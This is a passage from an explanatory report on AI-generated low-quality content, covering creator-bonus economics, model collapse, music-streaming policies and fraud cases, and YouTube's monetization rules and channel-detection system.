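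Meta can afford to wait much longer than OpenAI did. If Vibes cost $1 million a day, the quarterly total would be about $90 million, or less than 0.2% of Meta's advertising revenue for the quarter. The survival of Vibes is therefore weak evidence that people want it.

### A model of paying creators extra

If generated content slowly drives out work that viewers value, a platform could pay creators to keep making it. Chaimanowong works out when this would be profitable for a platform that can't tell generated items from handmade ones. In the model, viewers have different tastes within one subject, for example pictures of a dog playing with a tennis ball. Each creator makes at most one item, in one of two ways:

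- By hand, which costs money and produces exactly the kind of picture the creator prefers.
- With AI, which is free but produces a kind the creator can't choose, at random from what the model tends to draw.

An item earns more when many viewers want its kind and few other items supply it:

creator's revenue per item = (1 − γ) × (p / q)<sup>α</sup>

Here γ is the share of revenue the platform keeps, p is the share of viewers who want that kind of item, and q is the share of items of that kind. α measures how strongly scarcity raises revenue and is ½ in the paper's examples.

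If everyone works by hand and supply matches demand, the first creator to switch to AI earns the same on average and saves the cost of the work. Others then have the same reason to switch. Only the model's bias can stop them. For example, if the model draws some kinds of dog too rarely, pictures of those dogs become scarce and earn more, until they earn enough to justify drawing them by hand.

Suppose half of viewers want short-haired dogs and half want long-haired ones. In a balanced market a picture earns its creator $1 and costs $1 to draw. The table shows what happens when everyone generates and the model draws too few long-haired dogs:

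| Share of the model's pictures with long-haired dogs | Average income from generating | Income from drawing a long-haired dog, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.89 | $1.24 |
| 20% | $0.95 | $0.58 |

At 10%, drawing pays better, so some creators go back to it. At 20%, the model is good enough that the scarcity of drawn work no longer makes up for the cost of drawing, and all creators use the model. The threshold is about 14%. So when the platform pays nothing extra, all creators switch only if the model comes close enough to what viewers want.

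The platform loses revenue even when everyone is happy to generate. At 20%, it earns 5% less than with a balanced supply, because there are too many pictures of short-haired dogs and too few of long-haired ones. In this model, generated pictures are as good as handmade ones and "slop" means only that there are too many of the same kind, so the model doesn't cover the effects of bad content.

Chaimanowong proposes a fixed bonus for every item whose ordinary revenue reaches a threshold. The platform doesn't have to judge quality or detect AI, because scarce pictures earn more and so pass the threshold. In the 20% example, someone who draws a long-haired dog always gets the bonus, while someone who generates a picture gets it one time in five. A 46-cent bonus is therefore worth 46 cents to the person drawing and about 9 cents on average to the person generating. The difference is just enough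 to offset the 37-cent advantage of generating.

The platform gains less from the bonus as the model improves. If 15% of the model's pictures show long-haired dogs, a bonus of 12 cents is enough to get some people drawing again, and the platform earns most by paying about 63 cents. At 20%, it earns most by paying no bonus and letting everyone generate. No bonus removes generated pictures entirely, and the platform also pays it for generated pictures of the scarce kind.

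These examples assume that the platform keeps 85% of revenue, far more than the 30% to 45% that Chaimanowong gives as typical. Under the paper's profit formula for the 15% case, with the cost of a handmade item kept equal to a creator's usual income, a bonus raises profit only if the platform keeps more than about 77%. At the 55% that YouTube keeps on Shorts, any bonus large enough to work would lose money. A platform with a smaller share gets less of the extra revenue but still pays the whole bonus.

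The limit of one item per creator also matters because a content farm that publishes 10,000 clips will have some that pass any revenue threshold. Without the limit, a bonus would make each of those clips worth more, and the scheme could encourage farms to publish even more.

### What the simulation adds

The algebra covers a single round with a fixed AI model. To study what happens when later models learn from earlier output, Chaimanowong simulated ten rounds. The tastes of the 26,500 simulated viewers cluster around two points on a line, with 60% near one and 40% near the other. In each round, creators choose between making content by hand and generating it with AI, and the next round's model trains on what they posted.

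Without a bonus, the content drifted away from what viewers wanted. The first model reproduced the two clusters with small errors, creators posted its output, and the second model learned those errors and added its own. By the tenth round, most content sat halfway between the clusters, which few viewers wanted. Researchers call this model collapse. Bonuses kept some handmade items in the training data, so later models stayed closer to the two real clusters.

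In the table, the best possible profit is 0.9 a round, or 9 in total:

| Bonus, compared with an item's normal revenue | Items that qualify | Profit in round ten | Profit over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.705 | 7.602 |
| 150% | 10% or more above normal revenue | 0.788 | 8.163 |
| 150% | 5% or more above | 0.801 | 8.191 |
| 200% | 1% or more above | 0.762 | 7.759 |

The best bonus scheme raised profit by 14% in the final round and by 8% overall. The most generous scheme brought in the most revenue in the final round but spent too much of it on bonuses. In an earlier one-round simulation with a poorly trained model, the best scheme tried raised profit by only 3%.

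The collapse and these profit figures come from the simulation, not from a proof. The simulated platform keeps 90% of revenue, which makes bonuses look better than they would on YouTube. Each model also learns only from the previous round's posts on one platform. Real developers can keep their older data, buy more, and filter out items that look generated, so collapse would probably be slower in practice, if it happened at all.

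Companies that train video models on uploads to their own services resemble the simulated platform most closely. Sacra names Google, ByteDance and Kuaishou, which own YouTube, TikTok and Kwai. Large numbers of generated uploads could harm these companies' future models as well as their current feeds, and they would notice the harm to the models only when a later one turned out worse than it should have been.

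## Music streaming: labels, lost royalties and bans compared

Music services offer the clearest comparison of policies on AI-generated content because they receive many of the same tracks but set different rules, and several publish figures. Most of the rules apply only to tracks made entirely by AI, which the services call "fully" or "wholly" AI-generated.

### The royalty pool

Suppose a subscription service has a royalty pool of $1 million for the month, which it divides among tracks in proportion to their streams. If subscribers play 100 million streams, each stream earns one cent. If AI tracks add 2 million streams, the same $1 million has to cover 102 million, and each stream earns 0.98 cents. The original 100 million streams then earn $980,392, about $19,600 less than before. In general:

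loss to other tracks = R × A / (S + A)

R is the royalty pool, S is the number of streams of other tracks, and A is the number of AI streams. If the AI streams replace other listening, the loss is $20,000, almost the same as if they add to it. Musicians therefore lose nearly as much from automated plays of AI tracks as from the same number of plays by listeners who switch to those tracks.

The loss is spread across many musicians. One with 100,000 streams receives $980 instead of $1,000 and may not notice, but a record company with 30% of the streams loses about $5,900 a month and has the power to object. *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that music executives lobbied YouTube for months to stop subscription payments for fully AI songs, and pressed Spotify to do the same.

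### Fraud by automated listening

Because every stream draws on the pool, someone can earn royalties without an audience by uploading tracks and running software that plays them from many accounts. Suppose an account costs $10 a month and plays two-minute tracks around the clock. It would generate 21,600 streams in 30 days and, at 0.3 cents a stream, earn about $65, a profit of about $55. Audience dislike can't reduce this income because nobody is listening to the tracks.

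Streaming fraud doesn't require AI, but cheap AI-generated songs make it easier to hide. A billion plays of one unknown song would attract attention, so fraudsters have to spread the plays over many songs. Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, used AI to generate hundreds of thousands of songs and had bots stream them billions of times. The scheme earned more than $8 million in royalties, according to the law firm Venable (2026). If there were 200,000 songs and 2 billion plays, each song would have averaged 10,000 plays and about $40 in royalties, which would look unremarkable.

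Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, according to Gadget Hacks, which calls the case the first US criminal prosecution for AI-assisted streaming fraud.

The French service Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on such fraud. According to the Deezer press release *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), up to 85% of the streams of fully AI tracks on the service in 2025 were fraudulent. Deezer excludes streams from royalty payments when it detects manipulation. In the example above, removing 85% of the 2 million AI streams would leave 300,000, which would take about $3,000 from other tracks instead of $19,600.

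A service can therefore protect most of the pool by catching fake listeners, without deciding which songs are AI-generated. But the 85% is a maximum, and it includes only the fraud that Deezer caught. Deezer also licenses its AI detector to other companies, so it benefits when people associate AI music with fraud.

### Labels, filters and recommendations

The mildest policy relies on producers to declare their use of AI. Since March 2026, Apple Music has asked record companies and distributors to tag AI-generated music when they deliver it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*. In April, Spotify began testing AI credits that appear only if the artist discloses the use of AI. Spotify acknowledges that a track without a credit may still contain AI. A producer who expects a label to put listeners off can avoid one by not disclosing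 the AI.

Spotify also filters spam, and removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in the year to September 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. That is about 205,000 a day, more than all the music delivered to Deezer each day, so Spotify was probably also deleting older tracks. Giella (2026), in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*, says that Spotify has deleted 75 million AI tracks, but this is probably the 2025 figure, which covers spam of every kind. Giella also reports that Spotify said in October 2026 that it had taken more than 50 million slop and spam tracks out of its recommendations.

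An AI act with real listeners can survive a spam filter. The Velvet Sundown, a band created in June 2025, gained more than 850,000 monthly listeners on Spotify, according to *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025). In July its self-described creator revealed that the band was entirely AI-generated. Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* describes another apparently AI-generated act, Blow Records, with 1.7 million monthly listeners and a track with more than 11 million plays. At 0.3 cents a stream, that track would have earned about $33,000.

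Spotify has announced an "AI Persona" badge for AI acts because listeners complained about artist profiles that seemed human but weren't. The badge may reduce plays, but it doesn't change what Spotify pays for each one.

Deezer goes further, because it looks for AI tracks itself instead of waiting for producers to declare them. It has kept the tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists since early 2025, and has labelled them since June 2025. Uploads kept growing:

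| Date | Fully AI tracks a day | Share of deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | nearly 30,000 | about 20% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 | over 44% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% at the peak |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

The first row comes from Michigan Public (2025), the next two from Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*, and the June figures from Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Dividing the number of AI tracks by their share gives total deliveries. By that calculation, deliveries of all other music stayed at roughly 90,000 to 95,000 a day between January and June 2026, so AI tracks account for nearly all the growth in deliveries. The number of AI tracks seems to have levelled off since June, though the October release may repeat the earlier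 count.

Fully AI-generated tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer. If 85% of those streams are fraudulent, genuine listening to AI music makes up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams on the platform.

Deezer's policy of hiding AI tracks can't fully explain their low share of listening. *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (Resnikoff, Digital Music News, 2026) describes the listening figures from Deezer, Apple Music, Spotify and the Chinese company Tencent Music as largely similar. If services with different rules have similar shares, most AI tracks probably attract few listeners under any of them.

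Deezer nevertheless found that 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI track in their playlists. In its 2026 survey with Ipsos, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The two groups are different, and a single AI track in a collection of 500 would count. But the gap suggests that listeners who want to avoid AI music can't do so on their own.

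Deezer plans to offer a switch by the end of 2026 that removes AI tracks from a user's search results. In the 2026 survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out AI music, down from 45% a year earlier. The switch will affect how much AI music is played only if those users turn it on, and they may not be the ones who were playing it.

Since 21 July 2026, Deezer has also deleted AI tracks that are used for streaming fraud or have had no streams for at least six months. At 90,000 uploads a day, about 16 million new tracks would arrive before the first reached the six-month limit. Deezer still pays for genuine streams of AI music, and said in October that removing it or stopping payment more widely would need careful consideration.

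### Stopping royalties

YouTube announced on 4 December 2026 that it would exclude fully AI-generated tracks from payouts funded by YouTube Music and YouTube Premium subscriptions. The tracks can still earn money through YouTube's ordinary advertising scheme, which already requires videos to be original, according to *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music* (Kotzer, 2026).

The rule applies where AI tracks compete with musicians for a shared royalty pool, but it does not cover the advertising side. Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* also argues that advertising gives a service less reason to act, and the rule fits that argument.

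Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's business with record companies, told the Financial Times that a "huge influx" of low-effort music was drawing money away from human artists. But Constantin also reports that Diab said the financial effect on artists had not been significant so far. Diab declined to say how much AI music YouTube has.

A small share of YouTube's payments is a lot of money for people who make songs cheaply. YouTube paid the music industry more than $8 billion in royalties in the year to June 2025. AI tracks get 0.15% to 0.45% of genuine listening on Deezer. If they received the same share of YouTube's royalties, they would earn $12 million to $36 million a year. At 8 cents a song, $12 million would pay to generate 150 million songs.

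YouTube is also recommending low-quality AI music less and labelling songs in which AI played a significant part. The label covers more tracks than the payment rule does, so a labelled song can keep its subscription royalties if a person made some of it. The new policy comes with a tool that finds AI copies of a participating artist's singing voice so the artist can ask for their removal. Boles (2026), in *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts*, says the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, are backing the tool.

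Tidal, a smaller subscription service owned by the payments company Block, had already tried a stricter version. From 29 June 2026 it paid no royalties for tracks it identified as wholly AI-generated, and from 15 July it labelled them. Subscribers could also block the labelled tracks, which, according to Tidal's *AI Policy*, stops them from playing and removes them from personal recommendations.

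Wholly AI-generated tracks kept arriving after Tidal stopped paying royalties on them. On 24 November, Tidal said that they made up 43% of all tracks delivered to it in the previous 90 days, with a peak of more than 60% on 6 November. That period began in late August, about two months after the payments stopped. Telecompaper's *Tidal bans music track submissions generated entirely by AI* confirms that Tidal had labelled these tracks and removed them from the royalty pool.

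*TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026) reports that about 27 million tracks, or 6.3% of all the music on Tidal, were wholly AI-generated. Of these, 94% came from the song generator Suno, and about 96% had received no plays in the past three months.

Robert Andersen, who heads Tidal, put this more strongly, saying that 96% of AI songs receive "zero plays at all". That figure covers only three months, so some of those tracks may have been played earlier, and others may have been uploaded too recently to attract listeners. Tidal has not said what share of human-made tracks went unplayed, so the figure doesn't show how much worse AI music does. Still, only about 1.1 million of the 27 million tracks had any plays in that period.

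### Tidal and Bandcamp bans

Tidal will ban wholly AI-generated tracks from 9 December 2026. It will delete the ones it already has by early 2027, reject new ones, and forbid distributors from delivering them. Andersen expects to delete 29 million tracks, two million more than Tidal had tagged in November, probably because more will arrive in the meantime. He also expects to reject 80,000 to 85,000 tracks a day.

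Since Tidal had already stopped paying for these tracks, deleting them saves no royalties. Keeping all 27 million would cost about $27,000 a month, if each track takes up 50 megabytes and storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month. At these prices, the wasted server space Houghton cites would be a weak reason for the ban.

Tidal's main reason for its ban is that AI tracks make it hard for listeners to find musicians. Landymore (2026), in *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs*, quotes the company's statement that at this scale authentic music gets "buried". This is in some tension with the 96% figure, because tracks that nobody plays can't take many listeners from anyone, but they can still fill search results and lists of new releases.

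Impersonation is a better reason for a ban, because a fake track under a famous musician's name can attract that musician's fans. Tidal had already taken down more than 65,000 tracks that it suspected of impersonation. That is only about one for every 400 AI tracks in the catalogue, and Tidal could have kept removing such tracks without a general ban.

Bandcamp announced its own ban in January 2026. Bandcamp is mainly a shop where fans buy music from musicians, so it has no subscription royalty pool for AI tracks to dilute. Sellers upload to it directly, so the ban affects only people who chose to sell there. It is not known how many AI tracks Bandcamp hosted before the ban or has hosted since.

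The table puts the services in order of how strictly they treat a wholly AI track that breaks no other rule:

| Service | Treatment | AI uploads | AI listening | Royalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | AI Persona badge for acts; spam filter | not known | similar to Deezer's | yes |
| Deezer | Label; no recommendations; deletion after six months without plays | nearly 90,000 a day | 1% to 3% of streams, mostly fraudulent | for genuine streams |
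| YouTube | Label; fewer recommendations | undisclosed | undisclosed | advertising money only |
| Tidal, 29 June to 8 December | Label from 15 July; optional blocking | 43% of deliveries over 90 days | no plays in three months for 96% of tracks | none |
| Tidal, from 9 December | Rejection and deletion | 80,000 to 85,000 rejections a day expected | none, apart from missed tracks | none |
| Bandcamp | Ban | not known | not known | none |

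### Why uploads continued after payment stopped

Musicians without a record company usually reach streaming services through a distributor, which delivers their tracks to many services at once. Someone who uploads an AI song to a distributor can have it on Spotify, Apple Music, Deezer and Tidal the same day. Leaving out Tidal saves the uploader nothing, so the song will go there even if Tidal pays nothing for it.

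The number of uploads therefore depends on what a song can earn everywhere. If s is the share of a song's streams that take place on services that don't pay, then:

streams needed to break even = c / (r × (1 − s))

Here c is the cost of making the song and r is the royalty per stream. With c at 8 cents and r at 0.3 cents, and assuming that the remaining services pay from the first stream:

| Share of streams that earn nothing (s) | Streams needed |
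|---|---|
| 0% | 27 |
| 1% | 27 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 50% | 53 |
| 90% | 267 |

If Tidal accounts for 1% of a song's streams, the song needs less than one extra stream to break even when Tidal stops paying. Even if services with half of all listening stopped paying, a song would need 53 streams to break even. These are averages over all of a producer's songs, including the failures. If only 4% of songs get any plays, each of those needs about 670 streams when every service pays, and about 6,700 when 90% of streams earn nothing, at which point many producers would lose money.

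If distributors do send the same tracks everywhere, services with different payment rules should receive similar numbers of AI tracks, and the figures from Tidal and Deezer are similar. Tidal, which pays nothing for AI tracks, expects to reject 80,000 to 85,000 a day, while Deezer, which pays for their genuine streams, receives nearly 90,000. The gap should be much wider if Tidal's rule had put many producers off sending tracks there. Some of the gap may also come from the two services using different detectors.

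The 43% that Tidal reported is close to the 44% that Deezer reported in April, which suggests that little changed. A before-and-after comparison for Tidal alone would be better evidence, but Tidal has not published an upload figure from before June.

The numbers might also be similar because many producers don't care about money. Some people who make songs with Suno probably just want to hear them on a streaming service, and would upload them without being paid. Others may not have heard about Tidal's rule, or may expect their tracks to get past the detector. Fraudsters have another reason to ignore the rule, because they can choose which services their bots play the tracks on.

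YouTube's change could help separate these explanations, because its subscription service is much larger than Tidal. The number of AI tracks reaching other services should also fall if producers upload for money, but stay about the same if most of them are hobbyists. YouTube is still rolling out the change, and producers keep their advertising income, so even those who upload for money may not respond much.

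Tidal's ban is also stricter for distributors than its earlier rule. In June Tidal said it expected them to identify AI-generated content before delivering it, and from 9 December they may not deliver wholly AI tracks at all. A distributor could withhold these tracks only from Tidal, which would hardly affect producers. Or it could decide that handling them is not worth the trouble and refuse them altogether, in which case a small service's rule would reduce uploads to all the large ones.

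Distributors should be able to afford checking, since they have to examine each track only once, however many services receive it. But many distributors earn money from the people who upload, so a distributor that turns away AI producers loses customers to competitors that accept them. Pressure from record companies could change this incentive. Lockgroove, the music site that published Boles's article, reports that Universal Music has sued the distributor DistroKid over AI slop and that DistroKid has asked the court to dismiss the case.

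### Detection errors

All these policies except voluntary disclosure depend on software that can recognise AI music. Mistakes do more harm under stricter rules. If the software wrongly flags a musician's song, Deezer labels it and stops recommending it, while Tidal will remove it.

Tidal uses a detector from Ircam Amplify, the commercial arm of a French institute for research on music and sound. The company claims 99% accuracy and a false-positive rate of less than 0.02%, meaning that the detector wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 5,000. If 27 million tracks are 6.3% of Tidal's catalogue, it has about 400 million other tracks. Errors at the maximum rate the company claims would affect about 80,000 of them:

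400,000,000 × 0.0002 = 80,000

Wrongly deleted recordings would make up only 0.3% of the deletions, but there would still be 80,000 of them. If the true error rate were 1%, there would be 4 million. The claimed rate comes from a company that sells the detector, so Tidal's appeals process matters. Before the ban, musicians could challenge a wrong label through a support form. An appeal helps only those who notice that their track is gone, and someone with an old album and a few plays a year may not.

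Detectors also miss AI tracks. Deezer's tool recognises music from generators such as Suno and Udio, and Deezer says the tool is getting better at detecting music from generators it hasn't seen before. In 2025, Deezer's researchers acknowledged that it could detect songs only from certain generators and that people could get around it, according to Michigan Public. The published counts may therefore be too low, and the finding that 94% of Tidal's AI tracks came from Suno may partly reflect which generators the detector recognises best.

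Producers have little reason to evade detection when the only penalty is a label, but the threat of losing all royalties or having a track deleted makes it worthwhile to switch to a generator the detector doesn't know, or to alter the audio until the track passes. A strict rule can therefore make the detector less accurate over time.

### Where "wholly AI" ends

Tidal takes action only against recordings generated entirely by AI, which it says helps avoid false positives. In answer to a question on its policy page about a track that is 99% AI-generated, Tidal says some partly generated tracks may remain unlabelled. It also takes no action over AI-generated compositions, so a singer can record an AI-generated song and collect the royalties.

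YouTube's payment rule has a similar limit, because musicians who use AI to help write or produce a song can still earn subscription royalties. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, expects the change to raise questions about where YouTube draws the line.

These limits protect musicians who use AI for mixing or sketching ideas, but they also leave an easy way round the rules. A producer could add a short human vocal or guitar part to each generated song and argue that it is no longer wholly AI. At $15 an hour, five minutes of this work costs $1.25, which raises the cost of an 8-cent song to $1.33. At 0.3 cents a stream, the song then needs about 440 streams to break even instead of 27. The extra cost hardly matters to someone who makes ten songs a month, but it adds up to $125,000 for a content farm with 100,000 songs.

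So a rule against wholly AI music could still discourage mass production if the human contribution to each song took a person time. But a farm could have software paste the same recorded guitar loop into every song. The services would then have to judge how much a person contributed, which is much harder than recognising the output of a particular generator.

Traxsource, a download store for DJs, keeps tracks that human artists made with the help of AI tools and gives them a separate "AI-assisted" label. In *The AI policy and Labeling*, it acknowledges that "AI detection is an imperfect science" and promises a process for disputing labels. A separate category is easier to defend when the only penalty is a label, whereas a service that withholds royalties has to decide whether each track is eligible for them.

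## How YouTube, Meta and Google have tried to cut the reward

Google first ranked content farms lower in its search results in 2011, when the farms still paid people to write. YouTube, Meta and Google now face farms that pay almost nothing to produce each item, and have responded by ranking such items lower, refusing to pay for them or removing the accounts that post them.

### Demand Media and Google's Panda update

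In 2009 Demand Media chose its subjects with software that combined search data with the prices advertisers paid for keywords. Proofreaders tidied up the titles for 8 cents each, and freelancers wrote articles for about $15 or made videos for about $20. Revenue per item rose almost fivefold after the software replaced editors in choosing subjects. By 2011 the company's how-to site, eHow, was adding more than 5,000 articles and videos a day.

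Demand Media went public in January 2011. At the end of its first day of trading, investors valued it at about $1.9 billion, more than the New York Times Company.

A month later Google introduced Panda, a change to its search ranking. Google had asked people to rate websites by answering questions such as whether they would give their children medicine the site recommended. It then built software to find sites similar to the low-rated ones. Poor pages could lower the ranking of a whole site, so a farm couldn't make up for them with a few good ones. By late April, according to an outside estimate, visits to Demand Media's sites had fallen by about 40%. The company said its business model was still sound.

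Demand Media survived, partly because it also sold domain names, a business it split off in 2014. In 2021 Graham Holdings bought the remaining company, renamed Leaf Group, for $323 million. That was about a sixth of the 2011 valuation, though the split accounts for some of the fall.

Demand Media was vulnerable because Google sent eHow most of its readers and placed the adverts that brought in about a quarter of the company's revenue. Most readers came for an answer and had no attachment to eHow, so they didn't go looking for it when it fell in the search results.

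Panda also worked because each article cost enough that a fall in traffic could make it unprofitable. At the $6 RPM used earlier, a $15 article needs 2,500 views to break even. If a 40% fall cuts its views from 3,500 to 2,100, it loses $2.40. An article from GPT-6 Sol needs about two views to break even, so the same fall wouldn't stop anyone from publishing it. To deter a modern farm, a gatekeeper has to cut its traffic or its pay almost to zero.

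### YouTube's payment rules

On 15 July 2025, YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and clarified that it covers mass-produced videos. YouTube doesn't pay channels whose videos look as if they came from one template or are easy to reproduce in bulk. Its examples include slideshows with little commentary, readings of text from other websites, and AI-generated videos that add nothing of the creator's own perspective. A channel can use the same opening and closing in every video, as long as the substance differs.

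YouTube said that such content had never qualified for payment. It also told creators that using AI tools would not affect their eligibility, according to PPC Land's *YouTube clarifies inauthentic content policy changes*.

People upload more than 20 million videos to YouTube every day, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026). If a person earning $15 an hour spent half a minute on each, checking them would cost more than $2.5 million a day. YouTube's reviewers therefore look at only part of a channel that earns money or wants to. They may check its main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, the videos that account for most of its watch time, and its titles and descriptions.

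This sample suits reviews of content farms because a few hits bring in nearly all of a farm's income, so a reviewer who watches the most viewed videos has seen most of what YouTube is paying for. The penalty also applies to the whole channel, and YouTube can withhold earnings it hasn't yet paid out. If YouTube demonetised one video at a time, an operator with 1,000 clips could treat each loss as one more failed attempt.

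YouTube has stricter rules for children's videos. It can stop paying a channel that concentrates on low-quality children's content, including videos with jumbled storylines and videos falsely presented as educational. YouTube notes that confusing videos often result from mass production or automatic generation, a description that fits many of the Shorts the New York Times found in its tests. In March 2026, YouTube also ended advertising income for shocking or gory videos of young-looking people or animals in distress.

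Nobody outside YouTube knows how many channels have lost their income under the 2025 rule. Three months after it took effect, Kapwing still found 278 leading channels that published only AI-generated videos. Some of them may no longer have been earning anything. Demonetised videos stay online and keep collecting views, so view counts can't show whether the rule worked.

Demonetising a channel also stops only the money that passes through YouTube. The pet channel Three Minutes Wisdom could still earn commission from its shopping link, and a producer who sells courses could still use a demonetised channel to find customers.

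### The July 2026 guidance

Many creators didn't understand what "inauthentic" meant. Matt Halprin, who runs trust and safety at YouTube, acknowledged in an interview covered by Net Influencer that the term hadn't helped them much. The company therefore divided the rule into three categories, effective 16 July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026). Halprin said the policy itself hadn't changed.

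| Category | What YouTube won't pay for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic or repetitive | Videos that feel alike after several in a row | Characters who meet the same situation, with the same outcome, again and again |
| Unsatisfying or off-putting | Emotional formulas, and shocks that serve only to get views | A series about animals in exaggerated danger |
| AI personas on sensitive topics | Artificial characters who pose as human experts on health, law, money or politics | An AI "doctor" who recommends remedies |

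YouTube's other examples of off-putting content include unrelated AI clips joined together to surprise people. The video of a creature that becomes a spider and then a giraffe would probably qualify. The monkey channel with many variations on one scene seems to fit the "repetitive" category.

Only the rule on personas depends on the use of AI. A person who films the same prank 200 times breaks the rule on repetition, just as someone who generates it 200 times does. By contrast, the payment rule for music that Hutchinson describes depends on whether AI made the track. For video, YouTube doesn't have to prove how someone made a clip, but its reviewers have to judge whether it is repetitive or manipulative. Two reviewers could easily disagree about Garilao's kitten clips, which take some work but borrow characters from a popular meme.

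A rule against templates also works less well against generated content than it did against copied content. Making 200 videos with 200 different plots used to require a writer. A language model can now write each plot for a cent or two, so a farm can cheaply satisfy much of the rule on variation.

YouTube is also testing a survey that asks viewers to rate AI slop on a five-point scale, as Constantin (2026) describes in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. The answers could let YouTube act on dislike that doesn't show up in watch time. A channel with a million views would collect 1,000 ratings, which is plenty, even if only one view in 1,000 led to an answer.

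The ratings may not show which videos are AI-generated, because most people can't reliably recognise generated content and mark work down when they believe AI made it. A survey that mentions slop could therefore lower the ratings of a human narrator with a flat voice but not those of a polished generated video. Constantin also reports concern that Google might use the answers to train its own video models. Those models could then learn to make slop that viewers don't recognise as slop.

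### The channels that YouTube removed

YouTube can also close a channel, usually for breaking its spam rules. In December 2025 it closed two channels that published AI-made trailers for films that didn't exist. They had more than 2 million subscribers and a billion views, according to the OECD incident database entry *YouTube Shuts Down AI-Generated Fake Movie Trailer Channels* (2025).

A larger group of channels disappeared in January 2026. That month, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, called reducing slop a priority for the year and promised support for good AI content, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling 'AI Slop' Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). Kapwing rechecked its list of the 100 most-subscribed slop channels and found that 16 were gone. Their 4.7 billion views equalled about 7.5% of the views in its original study. Net Influencer's *YouTube removes major AI slop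 channels* reports that 11 had vanished completely, including two of the five largest, and the other five still existed but had no videos.

Kapwing estimated the 16 channels' income at $9.8 million a year, using the same Social Blade midpoints as its $117 million total, and the estimate has the same weakness. At the Shorts rate of 20 cents per thousand views, the channels' lifetime views would have earned about $940,000.

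Outsiders also can't be sure that YouTube removed all 16. According to IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?*, a spokesperson said only that the company had terminated several channels for spam. The owners of the five empty channels may have deleted their own videos, perhaps because they expected a penalty.

Some large operators clearly lost a business in the removals. CuentosFacianantes, which posted videos based on the cartoon *Dragon Ball*, had more than 1.2 billion views, and the religious channel Imperio de Jesus had reached a worldwide top 50. But Tubefilter's *YouTube has banned some slop channels* (2026) found several slop channels still in its latest top 50, including Riki TV and Rbrain Project.

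Two months later, DFRLab published a study of the war-news network, reporting that chatbot text had been left in the video descriptions, including offers to make further edits. A simple text search could have caught this, but channels in the network had kept getting views. The January removals may have concentrated on channels that journalists and Kapwing had already publicized.

Tani and Massara (2026), in *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'*, report that YouTube closed 20 channels in September 2026, just after their news site, Semafor, exposed a network of cheap political videos. These were the 13 channels Semafor had named and seven related ones. Human actors read the scripts, posing as independent commentators, while AI helped the operators produce them in volume.

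The network's use of hired human actors shows how operators can adapt to a rule on AI personas. But if an actor earning $15 an hour spends ten minutes on each script, a video costs $2.50 more, which takes another 12,500 views to earn back at the Shorts rate. Long political videos earn far more per view, so the network's operators could afford the actors.

### Finding farms by their connections

Google's engineers have described a detection system that doesn't depend on press reports. In *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) say it terminated 130,000 channels on a major video platform in six months. They don't name the platform, and Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* says Google hasn't confirmed that it is YouTube, though this seems likely.

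The longer version, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, explains how the system works:

1. One program looks for accounts that probably share an owner or a script, using technical traces and the timing of their activity.
2. Another analyses their videos for repeated storylines. It also measures how fast each channel uploads and how soon after opening it posted its first video.
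3. A language model reads a summary of this evidence and scores the channel.
4. The system penalises channels with very high scores and approves those with very low ones. People review the rest.

The system acts on groups of accounts that post similar synthetic content. This counters the tactic of spreading clips over many accounts, because the links between accounts become evidence against them. It also reduces computing, since one decision covers several channels. When a new video generator appears, engineers can adapt the language model by retraining a small part of it.

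The 130,000 channels belonged to 50,000 groups, an average of 2.6 channels per group. Either many of the operators were small, or the system found only part of each operation.

Mathur and colleagues set the threshold for automatic penalties so that about 95% of them would be correct in tests. At that setting, the system caught 83% of violating channels that used synthetic voices to tell stories, and 68% of those with generated sexual content. Out of 1,000 violating channels of each type, the results would be:

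| | Synthetic storytelling | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Violators penalised automatically | 830 | 680 |
| Violators not penalised automatically | 170 | 320 |
| Innocent channels penalised | about 44 | about 36 |

Human reviewers would catch some of the violators that the software leaves alone, but not those it approves. In a test on generated shock and gore, which the engineers class as a child-safety problem, 28% of the channels that the system would have approved broke the rules. That share depends on the proportion of rule-breaking channels in the test, so it may be much lower on the platform.

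### Creators whom the rules punish by mistake

A platform can move the threshold to reduce either kind of error, but doing so increases the other. Mathur and colleagues chose to let more slop through so that fewer legitimate creators would lose their channels. They also require evidence of a connected group of accounts, which protects someone trying out AI tools alone. This also protects a farm that uses only one channel or hides the links between its accounts.

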